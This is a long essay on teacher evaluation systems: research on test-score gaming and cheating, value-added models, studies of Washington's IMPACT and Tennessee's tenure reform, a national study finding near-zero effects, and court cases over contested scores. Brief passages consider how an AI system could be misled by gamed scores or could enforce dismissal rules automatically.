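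Schools can also change who takes the test. Figlio and Getzler (2006) followed individual students in Florida and found that after a new testing system began, schools were more likely to classify low-achieving and low-income students as disabled, which often meant their scores did not count. Cullen and Reback (2006) found similar behavior, to a moderate extent, in Texas, where exemptions rose for the groups whose absence would most help a school's rating. Some of the new classifications may not have been gaming, because the students may have needed the services. Other research cited by Jacob and Levitt found that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive students during testing periods, and that some schools served more calories on test days.

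Principals can make similar choices about teachers. In *Strategic Staffing?*, Grissom, Kalogrides and Loeb (2017) used records from a large urban district that also tested children in the grades the state did not. Teachers with better results were more likely to be in a state-tested grade the next year, especially in schools with low state ratings. Weaker teachers became concentrated in kindergarten through second grade, where children then learned less. A school can gain from this for a year or two, but those children then reach third grade and take the state test.

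### How much of this applies to teacher scores

All these studies are about schools' ratings or students' own pass marks. There is much less evidence on cheating by teachers who are rated individually. One study that Dee and colleagues cite found that a bonus program for teachers in Israel did not increase manipulation of test scores. That is only one program, but it is a reason not to assume that the cheating rates in Chicago or Atlanta apply wherever teachers are paid by results.

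Value-added scores remove one incentive for gaming. They have no pass mark for students, so a gain by the weakest child counts as much as a gain by one near the middle. But schools still choose who takes the test and who teaches which grade, and under value-added models those choices have consequences for individual teachers.

Cheating in one grade also lowers the next teacher's rating. In the earlier example, each point on last year's test raised a student's predicted score by 0.7 points. If fourth-grade staff add 10 points to every child's score, the predicted fifth-grade scores rise by 7 points. An honest fifth-grade teacher then appears 7 points worse, in a district where teachers typically differ from the average by only 2 points. That teacher can be penalized for a colleague's cheating or come under pressure to cheat too.

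Some administrators gamed classroom observations, the other half of a teacher's rating. In a 2018 review of the arguments in 15 lawsuits over evaluation systems, published in the education magazine Kappan, Kevin Close and Audrey Amrein-Beardsley describe principals who gave generous observation ratings to protect teachers with low value-added scores. In Houston and Tennessee, administrators admitted to adjusting their observations to match the scores. Amrein-Beardsley was not a neutral observer, since she had given expert evidence against New York's model, but these admissions came from the administrators themselves. Observations adjusted to match the scores can't serve as an independent check on them, and a district might take the growing agreement between the two measures as proof that both were accurate.

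### Teaching that test scores miss

A teacher can also have a low value-added score because the test leaves out much of what the teacher does well. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, Jackson (2018) used a method similar to a value-added model to estimate how ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina affected absences, suspensions, course grades and whether students repeated the grade. Teachers who improved these outcomes were often not the ones who raised test scores. Their effects on behavior predicted high school graduation better than their effects on test scores did. Using both kinds of measure more than doubled how much of the variation in teachers' long-run effects Jackson could predict.

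Petek and Pope (2023), in *The Multidimensional Impact of Teachers on Students*, found a similarly weak link between the two kinds of effect among more than a million students in Los Angeles. They then simulated dismissing the lowest-rated teachers. Rating teachers on both measures, instead of test scores alone, made the gains in most long-term outcomes over 50 percent larger.

These findings support the concern, formalized in the multitask model, that rewarding tested work may crowd out other valuable work. They don't show that this crowding out happened, because a weak link between two skills is not evidence that teachers traded one for the other. The simulation also assumes that no one would game the new measures. Teachers assign course grades themselves, so if a district dismissed teachers over those grades, it could expect the grades to rise.

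### Gains that were more than gaming

Some improvements under accountability also appeared on tests that schools had little reason to game. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2011) used scores from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that is given to samples of students and carries no consequences for their schools. They compared states that already had school accountability with states that first adopted it under the federal law. They found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade math scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, which is substantial for a national policy, but they found no gain in fourth-grade reading.

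*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming et al., 2016) followed Texas students into adulthood. When a high school risked the state's lowest rating, its scores rose, and its students were later more likely to finish college and earned more at age 25. When a school instead had a chance at a higher rating, its students gained nothing overall, and its low-scoring students ended up with less education and lower earnings. These schools had also put more low-scoring students in special education, where their scores did not count. The same rating system therefore led some schools to teach better and others to game the measure, depending on which was the easier way to a better rating.

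### When an AI learns from the results

Suppose an AI system compares two rules for rewarding teachers, each tried in many schools. The first raises real learning by 1 point. The second raises it by only 0.5 points but puts staff under more pressure, and in 5 percent of classes they alter answers, which adds 20 points to each student's score. The cheating raises the overall average by 1 point, so the second rule appears to produce a gain of 1.5. The system adopts it and learns that more pressure works. A larger trial would not correct the mistake, because the rule causes the cheating.

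The system could screen for suspicious classes before learning from their scores, but it would miss most small alterations and all lawful adjustments. People may also adapt to the screening. Jacob and Levitt note that a careful cheater can avoid an obvious block of identical answers by skipping some questions or altering different ones for different students.

Changing the rules often might not help either. As New York phased out 55 as a passing score, teachers inflated fewer scores at 55 and more at 65. An AI that moved a cutoff every year would probably move the distortion with it, and its older data would be of little use for understanding the new cutoff. Manheim recommends imagining how people could game a measure before introducing it. Teachers and principals are well placed to help, though they may not want to reveal every method.

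False scores also affect the decisions an AI makes about individual students. The Office of Governor Nathan Deal (2011) reported that thousands of Atlanta children were denied remedial teaching because their scores were too high. A system that assigned tutoring by test score would have passed over the same children and recorded them as succeeding without help.

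## Whether students gained when scores carried consequences

The threat of a low school rating helped some Texas high school students and did nothing for others, so neither theory nor the record of school ratings can establish what happens when individual teachers face consequences. Economists predicted large gains before most states changed their rules. Researchers have since measured the results in several cities, in Tennessee and across the country, and the average effect nationwide was close to zero.

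### The case for replacing the lowest-rated teachers

Hanushek (2010), in *The Economic Value of Higher Teacher Quality*, calculated that replacing the bottom 5 to 8 percent of teachers with average ones could move the United States near the top of international rankings in math and science. He estimated the present value of the future benefits at $100 trillion.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, the economists who had studied New York teachers' moves between schools, later worked out a version of the proposal from tax records. They estimated that having a teacher one standard deviation better for a single year raises a student's earnings at age 28 by 1.34 percent. They assumed that the same percentage holds for a whole career, which they valued at $522,000 as seen from age 12. Teachers in the bottom 5 percent are on average 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, so replacing one of them with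 an average teacher for a year is worth:

$522,000 × 1.34% × 2.06 ≈ $14,400 per student

For a class of 28, that is about $407,000. The district would need to know every teacher's true effect to gain that much. If it uses three years of test scores, the gain in the next year falls to $266,000 per class, because scores contain error and teachers change. Over the following ten years, the gain averages $184,000 a year. Waiting for a fourth year of scores would add only $4,000 and would keep a weak teacher in the classroom for another year. By their estimate, about 3 percent of the elementary math teachers selected under the rule would actually be better than the median.

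The size of the benefit is less certain than these figures suggest. Hanushek valued a teacher one standard deviation above average at more than $400,000 a year for a class of 20, or $20,000 per student. The estimate from the tax records is about $7,000 per student.

Either way, the money comes from a small change in test scores that affects a great many people. The average gain across all of a district's students is roughly:

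average gain = share of teachers replaced × gap between leavers and replacements × spread of teacher effects

In New York's elementary schools, the spread of teacher effects was about 0.14 standard deviations of student scores. The table's first two rows use the New York estimates, and the last two add invented complications.

| Situation | Share replaced | Gap, in teacher standard deviations | Average gain, in student standard deviations |
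|---|---|---|---|
| The district knows true effects | 5% | 2.06 | 0.014 |
| It uses three years of scores | 5% | 1.35 | 0.009 |
| Replacements are also half a standard deviation below average | 5% | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Principals also carry out only one dismissal in five | 1% | 0.85 | 0.001 |

### What the forecasts left out

The calculation assumes that average replacements are always available, that the remaining teachers don't change how they work, and that the scores stay as informative as they were when little depended on them. Chetty and colleagues warned that the last assumption could fail, because teaching to the test or cheating could weaken the link between scores and earnings. They suggested repeating their study in a district that judged teachers by the scores.

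Rothstein (2015), in *Teacher Quality Policy When Supply Matters*, questioned the assumption that schools could replace dismissed teachers without raising salaries. He simulated a labor market in which people learn how good they are at teaching and decide whether to enter the profession or stay in it. A dismissal rule makes the job riskier, so fewer people want it at the old salary. In his simulations, bonuses had little effect on who became or remained a teacher. Granting tenure to fewer teachers had more effect, but only with substantial raises for everyone else, and the benefits of this policy still exceeded its costs.

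Chetty and colleagues used Rothstein's model to estimate the cost of their own version of the dismissal policy. Dismissing the bottom 5 percent of teachers after three years would require raising salaries by 1.4 percent, or about $700 per teacher per year, compared with a benefit of about $9,250. By that estimate, the benefit exceeds the cost of maintaining the supply of teachers, although the district pays the $700 now and its students receive the $9,250 over the next half century.

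In an early draft, Rothstein (2012) reported that when measured performance diverges from true performance, the benefits nearly disappear while most of the costs remain. In a later draft, Rothstein (2013) cautioned that the size of the benefits depends heavily on quantities economists know little about.

### Either side of a line in Washington

In 2009, Washington, DC, introduced an evaluation system called IMPACT that came closer than most to what the simulations assumed. The district evaluated teachers using test scores and outside observers, paid large bonuses, and dismissed a meaningful number of teachers. Teachers rated "minimally effective" two years in a row would lose their jobs.

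The economists Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers just above and just below the cutoffs between ratings. Hyslop explains in *What to Think About the DC IMPACT Study* that teachers close to a cutoff should be similar whichever rating they receive, so later differences between them probably come from the rating. Noise in the scores helps because it makes which side of the cutoff these teachers fall on close to random.

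According to *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the threat of dismissal increased voluntary departures among low-performing teachers by 11 percentage points, or more than half, and raised the performance ratings of those who stayed by about 0.27 standard deviations.

Some of that improvement could come from which teachers left. Suppose there are 100 equally good teachers on each side of the line, and 20 leave from above it and 31 from below. If the extra 11 would have had the lowest ratings the next year, the average among those who stay will rise even if nobody teaches better. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal service that reviews education research, decided that a draft of the study did not meet its standards because the draft lacked the information needed to check for this problem. That decision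 does not show that the result is wrong.

Even with better data, this design couldn't show how Washington's students would have done without IMPACT, because teachers on both sides of the line worked under it. The comparison measures the effect of a worse rating within the system. But other studies reviewed in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) suggest that the district improved its teaching staff by keeping stronger teachers and replacing weaker ones.

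*Learning from teacher evaluations that work* (Blazar, 2025) found that IMPACT raised performance overall but produced inequitable outcomes by teachers' race and experience. The district later changed the incentives, especially for teachers in high-poverty schools. These changes reduced the racial disparities but did not eliminate them.

### Tougher tenure in Tennessee

Taylor studied two groups of teachers affected by Tennessee's reform, which took effect in the 2011–12 school year. Teachers in their first three years faced both the new evaluations and the new tenure requirements. Those in years four to seven faced the same evaluations but already had tenure under the old rules. Taylor used value-added data from 2008 to 2015 to compare each group with pre-reform teachers who had the same years of experience.

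Teachers with and without tenure both improved as soon as the new evaluations began. Value-added rose by 4.7 percent of a standard deviation of student scores for teachers without tenure, beyond the usual improvement early in a career, and by 2.4 percent for those with tenure. Taylor attributes the shared 2.4 percent to evaluation and the remaining 2.3 percent to the tenure rule. He equates the gains with up to two more weeks of teaching and $2,000 per student in future earnings.

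Splitting the gain this way assumes that evaluation helps new and experienced teachers equally. New teachers may benefit more from feedback because they have more to learn, in which case some of the 2.3 percent is due to evaluation. The total gain for new teachers doesn't depend on this assumption.

The gain of 0.047 standard deviations is also several times the average effect of dismissals in the simulations, although it applies only to the students of untenured teachers. Tennessee seems to have achieved it largely by changing how teachers worked. The simulations didn't allow for such changes, so in this case they left out a benefit.

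### When the outcome is the rewarded measure

Tennessee teachers earned tenure partly through their value-added scores, and Dee and Wyckoff measured improvement largely by the same IMPACT ratings that determined dismissals and bonuses. If teachers respond by drilling the format of the state test, a study that uses the rewarded measure will count the drilling as better teaching. Comparing two groups removes only the gaming that is equally common in both, and teachers who still need tenure have more reason to game the score because they have more to gain from a high one.

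A 2011 reform in Chile required teachers with the second-lowest rating, "basic," to be evaluated again after two years instead of four. *Evaluation Scores and Student Learning under Compulsory Teacher Re-Evaluation* (2026) reports that the ratings of teachers who completed the re-evaluation rose by about one standard deviation, while their students gained little or nothing. The reform would have looked like a great success to a district that tracked only the ratings. Some of the rise was probably chance, since teachers selected for a low score tend to score higher the next time even if their teaching hasn't changed.

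A rewarded measure can still show that people responded to a rule. To show that students learned more, a study needs an outcome that teachers had little reason to target, such as a low-stakes test, scores in later grades or college attendance. The Tennessee result lacks such an outcome, so it is good evidence of a response but weaker evidence of learning. It still deserves some weight as evidence of learning, because the threat of the lowest rating did help students in Texas.

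### Dallas, Houston and the seven sites

Dallas tied teachers' pay to a new evaluation system and also used pay to bring strong teachers into struggling schools. Taylor cites Dallas as evidence that such reassignment can raise achievement. Unlike the dismissals in the simulations, reassignment doesn't require anyone to leave the profession. Researchers also need to count the results at the schools the reassigned teachers left.

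In 2018, the policy group NCTQ profiled Dallas as one of six exemplary systems, along with Washington, Denver, Newark, Tennessee and New Mexico. Bleiberg and colleagues estimate that achievement in these six rose by an average of 0.09 standard deviations in math and 0.07 in English, and by as much as 0.15 in later years. The averages are only marginally significant. NCTQ had chosen the six partly because their results had improved, so Bleiberg and colleagues treat the figures as a description rather than proof that the systems caused the gains. Choosing six systems from dozens on that basis would produce an apparent gain even if evaluation had no effect anywhere.

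Cincinnati instead had expert teachers and principals observe their colleagues and give them detailed feedback. Its teachers became better at raising math scores but not reading scores. Chicago's pilot improved reading scores in the first group of schools, but neither reading nor math scores improved in the second group, which joined a year later.

The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's Intensive Partnerships program provided $575 million to improve evaluation in four charter school organizations and three large districts, which The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, names as Tampa, Memphis and Pittsburgh. The research organization RAND found that achievement and graduation rates were largely unchanged after five years, even with the money and willing districts.

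Houston, whose teachers later went to court over their scores, shows how a rule can change which teachers leave without changing much else. Bleiberg and colleagues list a study of Houston by Cullen, Koedel and Parsons among those that found more low-performing teachers leaving under new evaluation systems, but Wyckoff counts the district among the places where students gained little or nothing. The earlier formula suggests how both can be true. If an extra 1 percent of a district's teachers leave, and their replacements are one standard deviation better, the average student gains only about 0.001 standard deviations.

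### Forty-four states

Between 2012 and 2017, 44 states began requiring districts to use reformed teacher evaluation systems, some earlier than others. Six states, including California and Iowa, never did. Bleiberg and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate the national effect on test scores. For example, if scores rise by 3 points in states that have just changed their rules and by 2 points in states that haven't, the estimated effect is 1 point. The method is reliable only if scores in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the reforms, and the study found no sign of a difference in their trends beforehand.

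Bleiberg and colleagues used test results for grades three to eight from nearly every district in the country and found no average effect. They could rule out gains as small as 0.015 standard deviations in math and 0.009 in English, and increases as small as 1 percentage point in high school graduation or college enrollment. The journal version (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) puts the limits slightly higher, at 0.017 standard deviations and 1.2 points. The result did not change when they adjusted for other reforms of the period, such as weaker union rights and changes to school funding.

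A repeat of the analysis using the low-stakes National Assessment of Educational Progress also showed no gain. This makes the national null result more trustworthy than a gain on state tests would have been, because gaming would tend to raise scores rather than hide an improvement.

The estimates from Bleiberg and colleagues only partly rule out what the dismissal simulations predicted, though the researchers say they are precise enough to do so. By their own summary, dismissing 10 to 20 percent of teachers who don't yet have tenure should raise achievement by 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations. The limit of 0.015 in math excludes only the upper half of that range. More importantly, few states carried out anything like those dismissals. Unsatisfactory ratings remained rare, and many bonuses were only a few hundred dollars. The study is therefore a much stronger test of the policy that states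 adopted than of the one that economists simulated.

The central estimates are near zero, but a gain too small for the study to detect could still be worth having. The largest gain consistent with the math results is 0.015 standard deviations for one year, which at the New York rates would be worth about $750 per student in future earnings. Bleiberg and colleagues estimate that schools spend about $2 billion a year on teacher evaluation, or roughly $40 per student. Evaluation also took up to 19 days of an administrator's year, and teachers became less satisfied with their jobs and felt less secure in them, with no sign of higher pay.

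### Design or implementation

In *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?* (2026), Wyckoff, who co-wrote the Washington study, argues that teacher evaluation failed "in implementation rather than design." He points to meaningful gains in Cincinnati, Dallas, Chicago and Washington. If the idea were wrong, it should not have worked in any of these cities. He attributes the failures elsewhere to the limits of the mechanisms, a failure to share responsibility and a failure to adapt.

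Bleiberg and colleagues describe problems that fit this view. Some states changed their laws to compete for federal money but changed little in schools. Teachers' unions challenged the new systems in more than a dozen states. Most districts asked principals to observe teachers instead of hiring expert evaluators, and many principals were poorly prepared to advise teachers across so many grades and subjects. They prioritized the paperwork, which districts could easily check.

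Hess (2023) argues in *Teacher-Evaluation Policies Have Flopped. Where Did They Go Wrong?* that "there's no such thing as an 'implementation problem,'" because what matters is what happens to 50 million children in 100,000 schools. A law can require principals to observe every teacher but can't make them give good advice. He thinks reformers who blame implementation are excusing their own failure to foresee predictable problems. Wyckoff's account partly supports this view, since Wyckoff also thinks the politics of education reform made the failures predictable.

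Others blame both the design and the implementation. Education Next's *The Teacher Evaluation Revamp, In Hindsight*, written by someone who had worked on the Obama administration's policy, cites design flaws as well as a lack of capacity. An interviewee in Education Next's *Why Reforming Teacher Evaluation Has — and Hasn’t — Succeeded* doubts that anyone can fully separate the two, because many teachers objected to the design. A rule is harder to carry out when teachers oppose it.

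The available comparisons can't settle whether stricter evaluation systems helped students more. Bleiberg and colleagues counted how many of ten recommended features each state required, such as student test scores, several observations and links to tenure. States with seven or more did no better than the rest, which seems to count against stricter designs. But for those states the researchers could rule out only gains above about 0.04 standard deviations, while nationally they could rule out much smaller ones. They also counted what state law required, which may differ from what principals did.

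The local supply of teachers may matter more than the written rules. Bleiberg told The Hechinger Report that evaluation "only works well if there is a large supply of teachers to hire." In an early draft of the national study, cities surrounded by suburbs did best, while large county districts in rural areas did worse. This explanation is incomplete, because most districts dismissed so few teachers that they had few vacancies to fill. A plentiful supply might still help by making principals more willing to give low ratings.

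To separate design from implementation, researchers would have to define good implementation without looking at the results. They could record how many low-rated teachers left, how large the bonuses were and how often trained observers visited, and only then compare test scores. If districts that did everything the plan required still saw no gain, the design would be at fault. A stronger test would give a random half of willing districts extra observers and money under the same written rules. The seven Gates-funded sites come closest to such a test so far. They were screened and funded and had years to prepare, so their failure is hard to blame on a lack of resources.

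Part of the disagreement is about who is making the decision. Suppose a reform raises scores by 0.10 standard deviations in the one district in ten that can run it well and lowers them by 0.01 in each of the other nine. The national average gain is then 0.001, which is practically nothing. A district with good reason to think it is the one in ten should go ahead, and for that district Wyckoff's question about what such districts did right is the useful one. A federal government that wants all ten to adopt the reform at once would get only the average gain, so Hess is right about that decision.

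### Forecasting a rule that nobody has enforced

An AI system asked to forecast the effect of a new dismissal rule would probably start as the economists did, with records from before the rule existed. The New York records were about as good as such data get, but they could not show whether principals would give colleagues career-ending ratings, or whether college students would choose other professions because teaching had become less secure. Valid scores and a sound simulation were enough to establish what would happen if districts replaced weak teachers with average ones, but most districts did not make those replacements.

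Pilots provide some of the missing information, but results from Chicago's first group of schools were a poor predictor of results in its second. An AI that learned mainly from celebrated successes would be even less accurate. If it were trained on NCTQ's six systems, it might predict a gain of nearly 0.1 standard deviations for any district, although the average state gained about zero. It would do better to forecast each step separately, including how many teachers principals will actually dismiss and who will apply for the vacancies, and to check those forecasts against what happens before extending the rule to more schools.

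An AI with enough authority could enforce the written rule by making contract renewals depend automatically on scores. The national study offers little guidance about the effects, because lenient principals kept most states from trying this. Teacher shortages and pressure to game the tests could then be far greater than the 44 states experienced, and nobody would be able to stop a mistaken dismissal. In a state with 60,000 teachers, a rule that dismissed 5 percent of them would remove 3,000. At the error rate that Chetty and colleagues estimated for elementary math, about 100 of those dismissed would be better than the median teacher.

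## What the court records show about contesting a score

A teacher dismissed by mistake needs a way to show the mistake. Teachers' unions filed more than a dozen lawsuits over the new evaluation systems, and judges had to decide how much opportunity the law guarantees teachers to answer a score. They seldom ruled on whether the scores measured teaching well, but were more willing to consider whether a teacher could check a score and respond to it.

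Most of the federal cases relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars a state from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts read this as two protections. Procedural due process requires the state to give notice and a meaningful hearing before it takes away a protected interest such as a job. Substantive due process limits what the state may do even after a fair hearing, but most rules about public employment need only a rational connection to a legitimate goal.

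### Houston's 15 percent goal

Houston's school district began rating teachers with EVAAS scores in the 2011–12 school year. In 2012 it made low value-added growth a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The school board tracked departures among teachers whose scores were at least two standard errors below expected growth, and the district evaluated principals partly on whether it met the goal. Of the teachers rated ineffective, 20.3 percent left in 2011–12, 24.4 percent in 2012–13 and 25.0 percent in 2013–14.

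In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a suit by the local union and nine teachers, the district maintained that it had not terminated anyone solely for a low score. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas concluded that the record showed otherwise. The union's president had identified 12 members who lost permanent contracts over low scores, and the district had sent four teachers letters that gave the scores as the reason. It had also approved severance packages for dozens more whom it had proposed to let go for poor performance and a lack of student progress.

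All 12 union members resigned, retired or moved to other jobs without going through termination proceedings, so no hearing officer ever ruled on their scores. Smith held that a realistic threat to teachers' jobs was enough for the case to continue, because the teachers were seeking an order against the practice, not damages. Teachers with permanent contracts had a protected interest in keeping their jobs, and the others had one until their current contracts ran out.

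### Scores that no teacher could check

Texas gives a teacher facing termination a hearing, with a representative, the right to cross-examine witnesses and a chance to address the school board. The Houston teachers argued that these protections did not help them contest a score they could not verify. Federal appeals judges had long required districts to explain a termination in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in the reasons.

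SAS calculated the scores and kept its programs secret from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to, and that any teacher who tried to reproduce a score would fail. Rothstein, the economist who had questioned how well such models handle sorting, served as the teachers' expert. He could not reproduce the scores either, although he had far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

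For this part of the case, Smith took accuracy to mean only that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data, and he asked whether anyone could confirm that. He left aside whether the method measured good teaching. A score could be inaccurate in this sense if someone entered a test result wrongly or the code contained a bug. Houston gave teachers a general description of the model and a list of the students linked to them, so they could catch a wrong name, but they could not see all the test results used in the calculation.

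The district did not promptly correct errors even when they came to light. It told teachers that if it changed one teacher's information, it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's results. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility" and reasoned that nobody could verify one score without the data behind all of them.

That image probably exaggerates how far an error spreads. If a model compares 1,000 equally sized classes with their average, a 10-point error in one class moves every other teacher's score by only 0.01 points. Colleagues who taught the same students could see larger changes, because EVAAS divides credit among a student's current and past teachers. But Houston calculated scores to two decimal places and used sharp cutoffs, so even a tiny change could alter a rating. Smith's main point holds whatever the size of the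 error, because a teacher can't rule out a mistake in data she can't see.

### The air traffic controllers' samples

Smith based his reasoning on the Fifth Circuit's *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). Two air traffic controllers in Fort Worth had lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. Both denied using drugs. Their lawyer asked for the samples so that someone else could test them, but the agency had let the private laboratory throw the samples away.

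The agency replied that the controllers could still question the laboratory's director and criticize its general methods. The appeals judges decided that this was not enough, because a description of the methods might show that the test usually works but not whether someone had mixed up two samples. Because the tests were the only credible evidence, the controllers had a right to arrange their own tests of the samples. The judges threw out the results and reversed the decision upholding the dismissals. They also ruled that a private company's possession of the samples did not excuse the agency.

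The Houston teachers were in much the same position, with SAS in place of the laboratory. Smith thought their argument was stronger in one respect, because chemists agree on what a drug test detects, while the district admitted that scholars were still debating value-added scores.

The district's best reply was that the drug tests had decided the controllers' cases, whereas a hearing officer could give a value-added score any weight or none. Smith answered that an officer could hardly ignore the score when the district used it to define ineffective teachers and was trying to remove 85 percent of them. His reasoning is convincing for Houston, but it would be harder to apply to a district that treated the score as one minor piece of evidence among many.

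The district also argued that the teachers' rights did not entitle them to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said those secrets did not allow Houston to violate its employees' rights. If a secret algorithm can't satisfy due process, he wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact." Kappan's review of 15 lawsuits describes the ruling as recognizing teachers' claims to see how the district calculated their scores. The right Smith described is narrower. It protected teachers from losing their jobs over scores they had no means of checking, without entitling them to see SAS's code.

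### What the teachers lost, and how the case ended

The district had asked for summary judgment, which lets one side win without a trial if the other side's evidence could not support a verdict. Smith granted it on every claim except procedural due process. He therefore never ordered the district to stop using the scores, though his opinion was clearly critical of the practice.

One of the claims the teachers lost was that the scores had no rational connection to effective teaching. Rothstein had agreed in his testimony that there was "pretty good evidence" linking EVAAS scores to teachers' effects on test results. John Friedman, a co-author of the New York study that followed teachers who changed schools, was an expert for the district. Smith wrote that even if all the teachers' criticisms were correct, the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results,"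 so he did not need to decide between the two economists.

The judge also rejected a claim that the system was too vague. The district had told teachers that they could lose their jobs over a low score, and a rule can be clear even if it is unfair or prone to error.

In their last claim, the teachers said the district required supervisors to match their classroom observation ratings to the EVAAS scores. The district denied having such a policy. Smith found enough evidence for a genuine dispute about the facts, but no trial resolved it. The teachers had presented the practice as a violation of equal protection, which concerns how the state classifies people, and Smith did not see how adjusting a rating classified anyone. Some administrators admitted matching their ratings to the scores, but no court found that the district had told them to.

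The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers' press release *Federal Suit Settlement*, Houston agreed not to terminate a teacher over a value-added score that the teacher could not independently test or challenge. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to advise on evaluation. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it, as Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*.

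The union said the settlement ended value-added dismissals in Houston "as a practical matter," because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. By the union's account of the terms, the district could still dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could check. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Smith's reasoning, and judges elsewhere are free to reject it.

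### How little "rational" requires

Before the Houston ruling, states and districts had won three similar federal cases. Florida law based at least half of a teacher's evaluation on student growth, but the state's model worked as designed only for English teachers in grades 4 to 10 and math teachers in grades 4 to 8. Other teachers received scores based on their students' results in English and math, or on the results of students they had never taught. The trial judge upheld the system, although he wrote that the unfairness was "not lost on this Court," according to NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado.

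The teachers appealed and lost again in *Cook v. Bennett* (2015). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that officials could believe a good art or music teacher helps students do better in other subjects, or that a shared score encourages teachers to improve the whole school. The method could therefore be rational even if it was a poor one. The judges acknowledged that the method had treated some teachers unfairly, but left the remedy to the democratic process.

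Teachers in Tennessee brought a similar challenge in *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015). Theresa Wagner taught physical education in Nashville and had received the top overall rating two years in a row. Her school's growth rating, which was based entirely on tests in other subjects, then fell from 5 to 1 in a single year. Her observation results stayed high, but her overall rating dropped to 3 and she could not get a bonus. A similar drop at another school made Jennifer Braeuner, an art teacher, temporarily ineligible for tenure.

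Judge Aleta Trauger explained to readers who were not lawyers that a "rational" policy need not be sensible or effective, and that there may even be proof that it doesn't work. Officials don't have to give a reason for it, as long as a judge can think of one. But she gave examples of measures that would fail, such as rating teachers by whether Nashville's baseball team had a winning season. In an older case discussed in *Cook v. Bennett*, judges struck down a Mississippi school's rule that teachers reach a minimum score on the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate study. Nobody disputed that the exam could not predict how well someone would teach.

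Neither the Florida nor the Tennessee case tested the usual value-added score, which is based on a teacher's own students in the subject they teach. Another Tennessee case, *Trout v. Knox County* (2016), came closer. Mark Taylor lost a bonus because of a score based on 22 of his 142 students. His other four classes were advanced and took no standardized test at the end of term, Education Week (2016) reports. His fellow plaintiff, Lisa Trout, said the county had wrongly rated her on an Algebra II class. She had missed the deadline to file a grievance.

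Judge Harry Mattice dismissed both teachers' claims. According to Midpage's summary of *Trout v. Knox County Board* (2016), he did not consider the bonuses constitutionally protected property, so a dispute over them belonged under state contract law. He also found no constitutional requirement that a rating be statistically significant.

Mattice's statistical reasoning, which the Houston opinion quotes, was weaker. Tennessee moved a teacher out of the middle rating when the score was more than one standard error from expected growth, a confidence level of 68 percent. Mattice argued that this rule must be rational because a court can decide a civil case at 51 percent. But 68 percent is the share of exactly average teachers who would stay in the middle rating, not the chance that a low rating is correct. That chance depends on how reliable the scores are. At a reliability of one half, a teacher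 who scores one standard error below average has about a 76 percent chance of truly being below average. Mattice's conclusion holds in this example, but the chance would be closer to 50 percent if the scores were less reliable.

### One teacher's rating in New York

State law sometimes lets a judge examine a score more closely. Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher in Great Neck, New York, received 14 out of 20 points for student growth one year and 1 point the next, which gave her a rating of "ineffective." The share of her students who met state standards had changed only modestly, rising in math and falling in English. The state allowed no appeal, so she sued under a procedure that lets courts set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions by public agencies. A decision is arbitrary and capricious if it lacks a sound basis in reason or disregards the facts.

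*Matter of Lederman v King* (2016) describes the model's results for one of Lederman's best students. The student had scored 394 in third-grade math, at the very top of the state, and the model predicted 399 for fourth grade. The student got 64 questions right and two wrong, for a score of 377. Lederman's growth score for this student was 27 out of 100.

The state's expert replied that 26 of Lederman's 32 students had done less well than similar students elsewhere. He also found that 85 of the 100 teachers whose students most resembled hers were rated effective or better. This is good evidence that a teacher of strong students could do well under the model, but it does not explain why Lederman's own score fell so far in a year.

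Justice Roger McDonough threw out her score and rating. His reasons included her small class, the difficulty that top students have in showing growth, and her score's unexplained fall from 14 to 1. He put the most weight on the state's practice of fixing in advance how many teachers would get each rating, which meant that seven percent would be rated ineffective every year even if every student in the state improved.

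The rating system's weakness was that it called the lowest 7 percent of teachers "ineffective" without a separate standard for effective teaching. Ranking teachers is not arbitrary in itself, since any comparison with an average puts some people below it. Lederman's score fell from 14 to 1, and she was rated effective again the next year. Chance can move one year's score a long way, so the fall is less mysterious than McDonough suggested, but that doesn't make the rating trustworthy.

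McDonough canceled only one year's rating for one teacher, although Kappan presents the case as a ruling against New York's evaluation system. He declined to rule on the model because the state had already created an appeal process and barred the use of the growth scores in employment decisions through the 2018–19 school year.

### State rules in New Mexico and Houston

In December 2015, Judge David Thomson temporarily barred New Mexico from using its ratings to punish or reward teachers (KRWG, *Injunction Blocks New Mexico Teacher Evaluation System Until April Trial*, 2015). State law required evaluations to be objective and uniform, and Thomson found that New Mexico's appeared to be neither (The Washington Post, *New Mexico judge hits pause on controversial test-based teacher evaluations*, 2015). He compared the state's mix of measures to a cafeteria and called it "a Beta test where the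 teachers bear the burden" (quoted in Sawchuk, *New Mexico Court Halts Schools’ Use of Teacher Evaluation System*, 2015).

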